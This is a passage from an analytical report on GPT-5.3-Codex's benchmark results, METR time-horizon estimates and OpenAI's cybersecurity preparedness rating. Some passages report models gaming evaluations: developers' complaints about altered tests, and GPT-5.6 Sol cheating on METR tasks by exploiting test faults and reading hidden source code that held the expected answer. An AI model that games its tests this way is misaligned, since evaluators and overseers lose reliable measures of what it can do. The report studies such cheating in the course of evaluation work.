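The study covered agents from mid-2024 to mid or late 2025, so it doesn't include GPT-5.3-Codex, and its figure of one half can't be applied to a score of 56.8% on a different benchmark. The newer model may write cleaner code, but the three benchmarks OpenAI reported wouldn't show it, because their tests check what the code does, not how easy it is to maintain. The developers' complaints from February about over-engineered code and altered tests suggest that the problem hadn't gone away.

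### Scores since February 2026

According to OpenAI's audit, the best result on the public set of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By October 2026, the highest score a developer had reported was 89.9%, for Claude Opus 5.5 (Morph, 2026). If OpenAI is right that about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must pass many of the broken ones. Lenient tests, good guesses about hidden requirements and memory of the original fixes could all contribute.

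Scale AI's own leaderboard, which uses the same harness for every model, had a much lower top score of 61.5%, from Muse Spark 1.1. The harness may not account for the whole 28-point gap. GPT-5.4, a model from March, was still second there, so Scale probably hadn't tested many of the strongest newer models.

The best published entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0 used GPT-5.5 and scored 84.7%. Vals AI stopped running the test on new models because scores had bunched together near the top. Scores have also bunched together on version 2.1, which contains the repairs by Buchanan and colleagues. In Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 led on 1 October with 87.6%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 87.3%, both in Terminus 2. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) gives a higher score, 91.9%, which OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol in a mode that uses several agents at once.

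Scores in these later results still depend on the harness. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2 on the official Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard. OpenAI had reported 88.0%.

The Terminal-Bench team has since made harder tests. Version 3.0 began with 74 tasks, of which the best models solved about 34%. It also separates strong models more clearly. The team found that Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 points on version 3.0. For version 4.0, the team adjusted the time and computing limits, repaired more tasks and dropped those that had become too easy. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5.5 first on version 4.0 with 64.8%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 61.8% and GPT-6 Astra with 58.2%.

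GPT-5.3-Codex may still rank near the top of SlopCode Bench, which measures how well an agent copes when a program's requirements keep changing. Snorkel AI's summary puts "GPT-5.3", presumably the Codex model, second with 26.0%, between GPT-5.5 (28.1%) and GPT-5.4 (23.5%). The summary lists only these three models, all from the first half of 2026, so newer models may not have been tested.

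## General knowledge, office work and control of a desktop

OpenAI advertised GPT-5.3-Codex as having the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2, its general model, and claimed that Codex could now do "nearly anything developers and professionals can do on a computer". Combining those general abilities with Codex's coding skills could have weakened them, because training a model further on one kind of work can make it worse at others.

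### GDPval: office work judged against professionals

OpenAI released GDPval, a test of office work, in 2025. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Each task asks for a finished product, such as a sales presentation, an accounting spreadsheet or a schedule for an urgent care clinic. Graders compare the model's product with a professional's work on the same task. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

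GPT-5.3-Codex makes a presentation by writing and running code that produces the file. Graders judged its work at least as good as a professional's in 70.9% of comparisons, the same score as GPT-5.2. This supports the claim that the new model kept GPT-5.2's ability at office work, but it is not evidence of an improvement.

The test conditions behind the tie slightly favored GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI ran it at xhigh reasoning effort and GPT-5.2 only at high. GPT-5.2 might have scored higher at xhigh. The more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro reached 74.1%.

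OpenAI also gave GPT-5.3-Codex custom skills, "similar to those used for our previous GDPval results". A skill for presentations might include a script that turns each slide into an image, so the model can check for text that runs off the edge. If GPT-5.2 had similar help, the skills don't explain why the two models tied. Someone who asks for the same presentation without the skills may get a worse one.

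A combined score for wins and ties can also hide how often a model beats the professional. A model that wins 55 of 100 comparisons and ties 16 scores 71%, and so does one that wins 40 and ties 31. OpenAI didn't report wins and ties separately for GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI also published no GDPval score for GPT-5.2-Codex, the earlier coding model. If that model would also have scored about 70%, the coding models had never lost their general ability, so the merge could not have restored it.

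GDPval covers only well-specified tasks. Accountants often have to find out what a client needs before starting a spreadsheet, and GDPval doesn't test this. OpenAI reported a score of 83.0% for GPT-5.4 a month later, so there was still plenty of room for improvement on the tasks GDPval covers.

### Where the model gained and lost ground

With the release of GPT-5.4 in March, OpenAI published a fuller comparison of its models.

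| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answer expert-written multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | 92.4% | 92.6% | 92.8% |
| OfficeQA | Answer questions from a large archive of US Treasury documents | 63.1% | 65.1% | 68.1% |
| BrowseComp | Find hard-to-locate information on the web | 65.8% | 77.3% | 82.7% |
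| Toolathlon | Finish multi-step tasks with real software tools | 46.3% | 51.9% | 54.6% |
| Investment-banking models | Build the spreadsheets a junior analyst might build | 68.4% | 79.3% | 87.3% |
| FinanceAgent v1.1 | Research questions about companies, using their financial filings | 59.5% | 54.0% | 56.0% |

The GPQA Diamond result is a tie. The test has 198 questions, so a gain of 0.2 points is less than half a question. All three models also score close to the maximum, where differences are hard to measure. GPT-5.3-Codex evidently kept at least the part of GPT-5.2's science knowledge that GPQA covers. The 2-point gain on OfficeQA is also small.

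The largest gain is on BrowseComp, at 11.5 points. A question might describe an obscure article through several vague clues, and the model has to keep searching until it finds one that fits them all. Part of the gain may come from the search tool. OpenAI says it tested GPT-5.4 later than GPT-5.2, so the difference between those two scores also reflects changes in its search system and in the web. OpenAI blocks websites that contain the test's answers, and it used a longer list of blocked sites for GPT-5.4. It doesn't say when it tested GPT-5.3-Codex or which list it used for that model.

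In one Toolathlon task, an agent must read emails, save the students' assignments attached to them, upload and grade the assignments, and record the grades in a spreadsheet. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 5.6 points higher than GPT-5.2 on Toolathlon. The gain would be 6.2 points using the 45.7% that OpenAI lists for GPT-5.2 elsewhere in the same announcement.

On the investment-banking test, GPT-5.3-Codex gained 10.9 points and beat GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 71.7%. A financial model in a spreadsheet is a chain of formulas, so changing the interest rate on a loan should change every later figure that depends on it. Building such a spreadsheet is close to programming, so it isn't surprising that a coding model does well. The benchmark is internal to OpenAI, so outsiders can't check the tasks or the marking.

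FinanceAgent is the only test in the table where GPT-5.3-Codex scored below GPT-5.2, by 5.5 points. Both finance tests involve analysts' work, but they require different skills. GPT-5.3-Codex may be better at building a spreadsheet from figures it already has and worse at finding the right figures in a long company report. This is only a guess, because it improved on BrowseComp and OfficeQA, which also involve finding information. GPT-5.4 also scored below GPT-5.2 on FinanceAgent, so the drop is less likely to be a fluke of one run.

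GPT-5.3-Codex improved most on tasks where it had to take many actions in a row or write formulas, and hardly at all on questions it could answer from knowledge. One would expect this if OpenAI improved the model's training as an agent without adding much to its knowledge.

There is less evidence on general reasoning. OpenAI compared GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on advanced mathematics (FrontierMath), visual puzzles (ARC-AGI), questions about images (MMMU-Pro) and very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam), but listed no scores for GPT-5.3-Codex on these tests. A model that matches GPT-5.2 on GPQA could still be worse at mathematics.

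Later models score much higher on web search. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 91.5% on BrowseComp and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond. The GPQA gain is only 3.4 percentage points, but it cuts the share of wrong answers nearly in half, from 7.4% for GPT-5.3-Codex to 4.0%.

### Independent results

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis combines the results of its own tests into an Intelligence Index. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 53.6 on the index as it stood in early 2026, according to *GPT-5.3 Codex (xhigh)*, an unofficial page of benchmark results. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 57. This put GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI sold for programming, close to the best general models of the time. However, the index includes coding tests, so strength in coding can partly offset weakness elsewhere.

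The same page lists 91.5% on GPQA, about two questions below OpenAI's figure. It also lists 86.0% on tau2-bench, in which the model uses tools to handle a customer service case. OpenAI reported 98.7% for GPT-5.2 on the telecom part of that test. GPT-5.3-Codex may be worse than GPT-5.2 here too, but the two scores come from different setups and may cover different parts of the benchmark.

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort) vs. GPT-5.3 Codex (xhigh)* gives GPT-5.3-Codex an estimated score of 33 on version 4.3 of the index. Its score fell because Artificial Analysis had replaced some of the tests with harder ones. GPT-6 Astra's score also fell, from 61.2 on version 4.1.1 to 53 on version 4.3, where it tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for first place, 20 points ahead of GPT-5.3-Codex.

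The ten tests in version 4.3 include office work, command-line tasks, physics problems and long documents. Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has almost the same overall score as GPT-5.3-Codex but different strengths.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 42% | 36% |
| CritPt | Physics reasoning | 17% | 15% |
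| AA-LCR v1.1 | Reasoning over long texts | 83% | 77% |
| AA-Omniscience | Facts, with a penalty for wrong answers | 11 | −4 |
| AA-Briefcase | Office work done as an agent | 866 | 1178 |

AA-Omniscience scores range from −100 to 100. Correct answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and questions that the model declines to answer count as zero. A model that got 50 of 100 questions right, got 39 wrong and declined 11 would score 11. A score of −4 means the model gave more wrong answers than right ones.

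So GPT-5.3-Codex did better on all four tests of knowledge and reasoning, and much worse at office work. AA-Briefcase uses an Elo scale, like the ratings of chess players. On the usual version of that scale, a model that is 312 points behind should win about one comparison in seven:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(312 ÷ 400)) ≈ 0.14

This is only a rough guide, because Artificial Analysis also counts how many of a task's requirements the model meets. But the gap is large, and it fits the 12-point jump on GDPval between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. Models seem to have improved quickly at office work in the months after February 2026.

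The score on Humanity's Last Exam also fills part of the gap in OpenAI's table. Artificial Analysis measured 42% for GPT-5.3-Codex, while OpenAI reported 34.5% for GPT-5.2 without tools. These scores give no sign that GPT-5.3-Codex does worse than GPT-5.2, but they aren't good evidence that it does better, because two testers can differ by several points on the same model.

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.2 Codex (Xhigh)* lists an index score of 29 for the earlier coding model. If that score and GPT-5.3-Codex's 33 come from the same version of the index, the newer model gained 4 points. Vals AI lists an average accuracy of 62.36% for GPT-5.3-Codex across its own tests, but that average mixes coding with other subjects and is listed without a matching figure for GPT-5.2.

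### How OSWorld-Verified works

GPT-5.3-Codex improved most at operating a desktop computer. In OSWorld-Verified, which tests this skill, the agent has to use ordinary programs through the screen, as a person would. One task is to turn on the "Do Not Track" setting in Chrome.

The harness starts a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and sends the model the instruction and a screenshot. The model finds Chrome's menu button in the image and outputs an action, such as a click 1,890 pixels from the left and 90 from the top. The harness moves the mouse there, clicks, and takes another screenshot, which shows the open menu. The model clicks "Settings" and continues through the privacy pages until it reaches the right switch.

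When the model stops or runs out of steps, a program checks the final state of the computer, in this example whether "Do Not Track" is on. The model gets no credit for reaching the right page but clicking next to the switch, or for reporting that it has finished when it hasn't.

The original OSWorld had 369 tasks involving websites, desktop programs, files and work across several applications. According to Steel.dev's *OSWorld* (2026), people completed 72.36% of them and the best early model completed 12.24%. In July 2025 its developers repaired tasks that users had reported as faulty and renamed the test OSWorld-Verified, according to their project page, *OSWorld*.

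The number of steps an agent is allowed to take greatly affects its score. In Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100.

### From 64.7% to 74.0% in a month

OpenAI published two sets of scores for GPT-5.3-Codex on OSWorld-Verified, one at the launch in February and one with GPT-5.4 in March.

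| Model | February | March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 47.3% | +9.4 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 38.2% | Not listed | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% | 74.0% | +9.3 |
| Lead of GPT-5.3-Codex over GPT-5.2 | 26.8 points | 26.7 points | −0.1 |

OpenAI attributes GPT-5.3-Codex's higher score to a new API setting that keeps images at their original resolution. Without it, the system may shrink a large screenshot before the model receives it. Suppose it halves the width of a screenshot from 1,920 pixels to 960. A checkbox 16 pixels wide shrinks to 8, and a 5-pixel error in where the model places a click on the small image becomes a 10-pixel error on the real screen. OpenAI says early users of the setting saw strong gains in click accuracy.

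The announcement doesn't explain why GPT-5.2's score rose. The score rose by almost the same amount, so OpenAI probably retested GPT-5.2 with the same setting.

GPT-5.3-Codex's lead over GPT-5.2 barely changed, which makes it the most reliable part of these results. The lead is about 99 of 369 tasks, far more than chance could explain. GPT-5.2-Codex was level with GPT-5.2 in February, so GPT-5.3-Codex can't have inherited the improvement from either model. OpenAI must have added it in training, although it hasn't explained how.

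The comparison with people is much less stable. GPT-5.3-Codex was about 8 points below the human level in February and 1.6 points above it in March. That 1.6-point lead amounts to about six tasks and is smaller than the 2.3-point standard error from the choice of tasks. The human figure also comes from OSWorld before the repairs, so people and models didn't face exactly the same test. GPT-5.3-Codex seems to have reached roughly human accuracy on these short tasks when it received full-size screenshots, though it still failed about one in four.

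The new setting also moved GPT-5.3-Codex ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic reported 72.7%, according to Steel.dev. GPT-5.3-Codex was 8 points below that score in February and 1.3 points above it in March.

Other companies' scores moved in similar ways. Claude Mythos Preview rose from 79.6% to 85.4% after Anthropic revised its harness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% on the official leaderboard but 78.5% in Anthropic's revised harness, both with a limit of 100 steps. The harness alone can account for a gap of a few points, as on the coding benchmarks.

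The higher score is legitimate, because GPT-5.3-Codex could do more than it showed with small images, and a developer who turned on the new setting would benefit. But the February score better reflects what developers could get that month, because OpenAI didn't introduce the setting until March. The official leaderboard that Yutori copied has no entry for GPT-5.3-Codex, so both scores come from OpenAI's own tests.

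### Desktop scores since then

The best officially verified result on Yutori's July 2026 list is 90.2%, from Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which can run code as well as use the mouse and keyboard. Claude Fable 5 had the best score without running code, 86.0%. By October, Alibaba had reported 86.1% for Qwen3.8-Max. OpenAI's models improved more slowly at first. GPT-5.4 scored 75.0%, only a point above GPT-5.3-Codex, and GPT-5.5 scored 78.7%, according to R&D World (2026).

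Because scores on the first OSWorld were already near the maximum, the researchers released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026. Steel.dev reports that its tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours and that agents need an average of about 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 in the first version. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at 72.6% on the part of the new test that works without internet access, at roughly 40 minutes per task. That score is not directly comparable to GPT-5.3-Codex's 74.0% on the earlier test, because the new tasks are far longer and the new score gives partial credit for unfinished work. Scores on OSWorld 2.0 are still low when only fully completed tasks count.

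## How long a task it could finish

On 20 February 2026, METR estimated that GPT-5.3-Codex had a 50% time horizon of about 6.5 hours. This means METR expected the model to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert about 6.5 hours. The estimate was level with GPT-5.2's and less than half of Claude Opus 4.6's. A time horizon indicates how difficult the tasks are, which a score such as 74.0% on OSWorld-Verified does not show by itself.

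### Timing the tasks on people

The test suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range in length from one second to more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program can grade the result. A long task must also be connected work, not a series of separate short tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts solving 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals another problem.

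To find out how long a task takes, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do it as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR leaves out failed attempts and, if several people succeed, takes the geometric mean of their times, so times of 2 and 8 hours give √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates its length.

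For most of the longest tasks, the time a person would need is estimated, not measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced the current suite in January 2026, counts 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and people had completed only 5 of them under timed conditions. METR found that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 4 of the true length, so a task listed at 8 hours could easily take 2 hours or 32. This uncertainty matters for GPT-5.3-Codex because the task length at which it succeeds half the time is close to the long end of the suite.

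### From passes and failures to hours

The model attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The fitted values of h and β are those that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Similar tasks belong to families, and each task in a large family counts for less. In a family of 16, each task has a quarter of the usual weight.

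When a task's length t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p = σ(0) = 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Since σ(x) is 0.8 when x = log 4, the task length has to satisfy β(log h − log t) = log 4. Solving for t gives:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The original figures for GPT-5.3-Codex were 390 minutes at 50% and 47 minutes at 80%, which imply a β of about 0.655:

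390 × (1/4)^(1/0.655) ≈ 47 minutes

With h and β known, the formula gives a prediction for a task of any length.

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success of GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 47 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 68% |
| 6.5 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 36% |

The predicted success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. To raise it from 50% to 80%, a programmer would have to choose tasks about one-eighth as long.

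### The February result

GPT-5.3-Codex ran at high reasoning effort, one level below the xhigh setting OpenAI used for its launch benchmarks. It might have done better at xhigh, although on SWE-rebench the higher setting barely changed its single-attempt success rate.

GPT-5.3-Codex's result of 390 minutes (6.5 hours) was four minutes, or about 1%, below GPT-5.2's. That difference is far too small to show that either model was better, although the *AGI Progress Journal* (2026) called it a regression. GPT-5.3-Codex's result was 22% higher than the 5 hours 20 minutes that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached on the same suite. The AI Daily Brief's comparison implied a 35% lead because it used Opus 4.5's result of 4 hours 49 minutes from the older, smaller suite.

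OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of 214 minutes on the same suite, so the company's figure rose by a factor of 1.8 in six months. At that pace it would double about every seven months, the long-run rate METR measured from 2019 to 2025. The rate since 2023 was faster, doubling the horizon every 131 days, and would have brought OpenAI's figure to about 9 hours by February.

Each horizon has a wide confidence interval. To calculate it, METR repeatedly draws random samples of its task families, tasks and attempts, fits a new curve to each sample, and keeps the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. For Opus 4.5, the interval on the current suite ran from 170 to 729 minutes around an estimate of 320. If the interval for GPT-5.3-Codex had the same proportions, it would run from about 3.5 to 15 hours.

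The choice of harness seems to matter less here than on Terminal-Bench. METR (2026) ran GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe, a METR harness that generates several possible actions at each step, rates them and carries out the best one. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% of the resampled data sets, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. GPT-5 in Codex often ended with an offer, such as to save its changes to Git, even though there was no user to respond.

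The agents in that comparison had large token budgets, with 16 million tokens for GPT-5. This fits the finding by Buchanan and colleagues that most of Codex's advantage on Terminal-Bench disappears when agents have more time. But OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex specifically for Codex, while GPT-5 was a general model. METR thought a Codex model could plausibly gain more from the Codex harness but doubted that the gain would exceed a factor of two, which would still be enough to turn 6.5 hours into 13.

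### The correction of 3 March

Eleven days after publishing the result, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The fitting procedure penalized large values of β, which made the curves flatter than the data supported. For a strong model, this made the 50% horizon too long and the 80% horizon too short, because a flatter curve falls to 80% at a shorter task length and to 50% at a longer one. METR reported that removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

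The correction cut Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by 17%, from 14.5 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes. It cut GPT-5.2's by 11%, from 6.6 hours to about 5.9, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A cut of at most 20% would leave GPT-5.3-Codex with a horizon between 5.2 and 6.5 hours. If it fell by the same share as GPT-5.2, its horizon would be about 5.8 hours, and the two models would still be about equal.

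| Model | 50% horizon, February | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.5 hours | 12.0 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.6 hours | About 5.9 hours |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 6.5 hours | About 5.8 hours (estimated from GPT-5.2's drop) |

Opus 4.6 had about twice the time horizon of GPT-5.3-Codex both before and after the correction. Comparing Opus 4.6's corrected 12 hours with GPT-5.3-Codex's uncorrected 6.5 hours makes the gap look smaller.

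METR added GPT-5.4 on 10 April, with a time horizon of 5 hours 42 minutes at xhigh. That was no longer than the horizons of the two OpenAI models before it, although GPT-5.4 clearly beat GPT-5.3-Codex on GDPval and Vibe Code Bench.

### What 6.5 hours does not mean

The time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent runs. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Choi's 25-hour run with GPT-5.3-Codex is therefore consistent with a horizon of 6.5 hours.

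The people timed were also new to each project. If a freelancer who has never seen the shop's code needs 6.5 hours to replace the payment library, and the shop's own programmer needs two, this is a 6.5-hour task on METR's scale. Handing it to the agent saves the programmer only two hours, and may save nothing if the attempt fails.

A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of such tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For a programmer, running the same job again would help only with the mixed group.

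Many jobs need much higher reliability. METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. GPT-5.3-Codex's 98% horizon is about one minute according to the formula. This estimate is only illustrative, because METR says its task suite is too small to measure reliability of 99% or more, and 98% is close to that.

The 6.5-hour figure applies only to software tasks. When METR used the same method on tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. At those ratios, 6.5 hours would become 4 to 10 minutes. The ratios come from earlier models, and GPT-5.3-Codex improved so much on OSWorld-Verified that its gap may be smaller.

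Real software work is also messier than the test tasks, which have clear goals, automatic grading and no colleagues to consult. METR's study of merged changes found that a project's maintainers may not accept code that passes such grading. METR adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work a company can automate. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to sort out.

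### Whether the horizon can rank models

In a note of 20 March 2026, METR estimated how much each source of uncertainty could change the results.

| Source of uncertainty | Possible effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | Usually 5% to 10% either way, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
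| Errors in the task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for the strongest models, with anything from 0% to 60% possible |
| More complex statistical models | Unclear, but probably within the confidence interval |

The confidence intervals account for only the first of these. Most of the others would lower the horizons of recent models, so the published figures are more likely to be too high than too low.

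Because of the curve's shape, better results can give a model a shorter time horizon. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve, which can lengthen the 50% horizon. When METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

The public tasks, about 15% of the suite, matter most for the comparison with GPT-5.3-Codex. Without them, the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from a few machine-learning research tasks on which it did far better than Opus 4.5. If removing the public tasks changed the horizon of GPT-5.3-Codex by no more than 10%, as it did for most models, the lead of Opus 4.6 would shrink from about 100% to between 10% and 40%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks,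 and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

The intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap even though the models came out 15 months apart, and critics argue that intervals this wide can't separate models whose abilities obviously differ. METR says that comparisons between models are a bit more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because all the models take the same test. If the long tasks happen to be unusually hard for AI, every model's horizon falls together and the order changes less. METR also says that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

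By that standard, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are tied, and Opus 4.6 is probably ahead of all three by an uncertain amount. The AI Daily Brief reported that the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was 98 hours in February. METR's Joel Becker said of that result in Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, "We're increasingly nervous about the measurements that we're putting out there."

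The 80% horizon is no more certain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outside reanalysis, argues that the published 80% horizons are about ten times too long because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. Some one-hour tasks are much harder than others, and a model has to complete many of the hard ones to succeed on 80%. On this view, GPT-5.3-Codex's 80% horizon should be closer to 5 minutes than the published 47. METR's own alternative curves mostly lengthen the 80% horizon, in some cases doubling it.

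### Forecasts before the result

Before the February result came out, a forecaster asked followers on Twitter to predict it. Their average guess was 8.7 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex, which was a third too high, and 7.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, about half the 14.5 hours first reported. They wrongly expected GPT-5.3-Codex to score higher than Opus 4.6.

The forecaster also made a statistical prediction by combining scores from ten benchmarks into one measure of ability and using eight earlier models to relate that measure to time horizons. The prediction for GPT-5.3-Codex was close to the crowd's, but the one for Opus 4.6 was much higher, mostly because Opus 4.6 had scored very high on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The forecaster suspected that both companies had published their most flattering benchmarks, and finally guessed about 8.25 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex and 8.7 for Opus 4.6.

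Adding the scores of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then changed the forecasting model's estimates of how difficult each benchmark was, which moved GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead of Opus 4.6. The first version had correctly put Opus 4.6 ahead, so the extra data made the order wrong. With only a few published scores for each new model, one unusual result could determine the forecast.

The forecast for GPT-5.3-Codex may have been too high partly because it relied on OpenAI's scores at xhigh reasoning effort, while the test used high. The error was also small compared with the measure's uncertainty. A true horizon of 8.7 hours would be well within a factor of two of the reported 6.5 hours.

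### Beyond 16 hours

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, described the suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the strongest models could already complete most of its tasks. None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so there is little data on where a very strong model's success rate falls to half. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of probably at least 16 hours, and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. As of September, METR's page listed no horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

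Cheating was a further problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested before its release in June 2026. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one case, the model found hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested in its simple ReAct harness, and the time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

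| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the most important long tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Even the standard figure can't be compared closely with GPT-5.3-Codex's 6.5 hours, because an attempt that ends in cheating doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly.

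Longer tasks would let the test measure longer time horizons, but they are slow and expensive to make, and someone has to spend days on each one to time it. METR and the research group Epoch AI built a set of longer tasks called MirrorCode, but models could solve part of it before it was finished.

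## Tests of cybersecurity and AI research ability

METR's time horizon combines software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity in one figure. OpenAI tests cybersecurity and AI research separately, because a model that is very good at either could be dangerous. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. It judged the model to be below High in AI self-improvement, the ability to do the research that produces better AI.

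### What "High" means

Strong hacking skills could allow attacks on a much larger scale, and AI that speeds up AI research could become harder for people to control. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to having safeguards in place before it releases a model with such abilities. The table paraphrases the two definitions of High, as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

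| Category | The model is High if it | Decision on GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Removes existing limits on the scale of cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of security flaws that matter in practice | High, as a precaution |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024 | Below High |

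OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model met the definition, although it had no definitive evidence that the model did. For self-improvement, OpenAI said the model's test results were low enough to rule out a High rating.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" in a post quoted in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026). OpenAI was more careful in the system card, where it says it can't be certain that the model has these abilities.

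OpenAI chose its cybersecurity tests by studying past attacks that did severe harm. These attacks all required the attacker to find advanced security flaws, carry out an operation from start to finish, and do so consistently. OpenAI uses one test for each of these skills. A model has to pass all three before OpenAI considers whether it might have High cybersecurity capability, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass them all. OpenAI didn't state the passing scores.

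### Capture-the-flag challenges

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program or system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. OpenAI used public challenges that its own expert judged to require professional-level skill. They cover web applications, other software and cryptography, and each involves at least two linked steps. The model works on a Linux machine with common security tools installed.

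OpenAI published two accounts of the capture-the-flag (CTF) result on the same day, and they don't match. In the launch announcement, OpenAI lists 77.6% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 67.7% for GPT-5.2, a gain of about ten points over both. In the system card, OpenAI says GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex, with "no material change in peak CTF performance".

The word "peak" may explain the difference. The system card uses pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, which OpenAI estimated from 16 attempts at each challenge. If a model succeeds in s of the 16 attempts, the usual formula is:

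pass@12 = 1 − C(16 − s, 12) ÷ C(16, 12)

C(n, 12) is the number of ways to choose 12 attempts out of n. Under the formula, most of the credit comes from the first one or two successes.

| Successes in 16 attempts | pass@1 | pass@12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 75% |
| 2 | 13% | 95% |
| 4 | 25% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 50% | 100% |

A model that goes from 4 successes to 8 doubles its pass@1 score but barely raises its pass@12 score. If the launch figures are averages over single attempts, GPT-5.3-Codex became more reliable on challenges its predecessor already solved some of the time.

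This explanation is likely but not certain, because OpenAI didn't say how it calculated the launch figures. The figures may come from a different set of challenges, since OpenAI didn't describe the challenges as professional level in its announcement. Either way, the ten-point gain is weak evidence that the model could solve harder challenges than before. The challenges are also public, so contamination could have raised every model's score.

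### CVE-Bench

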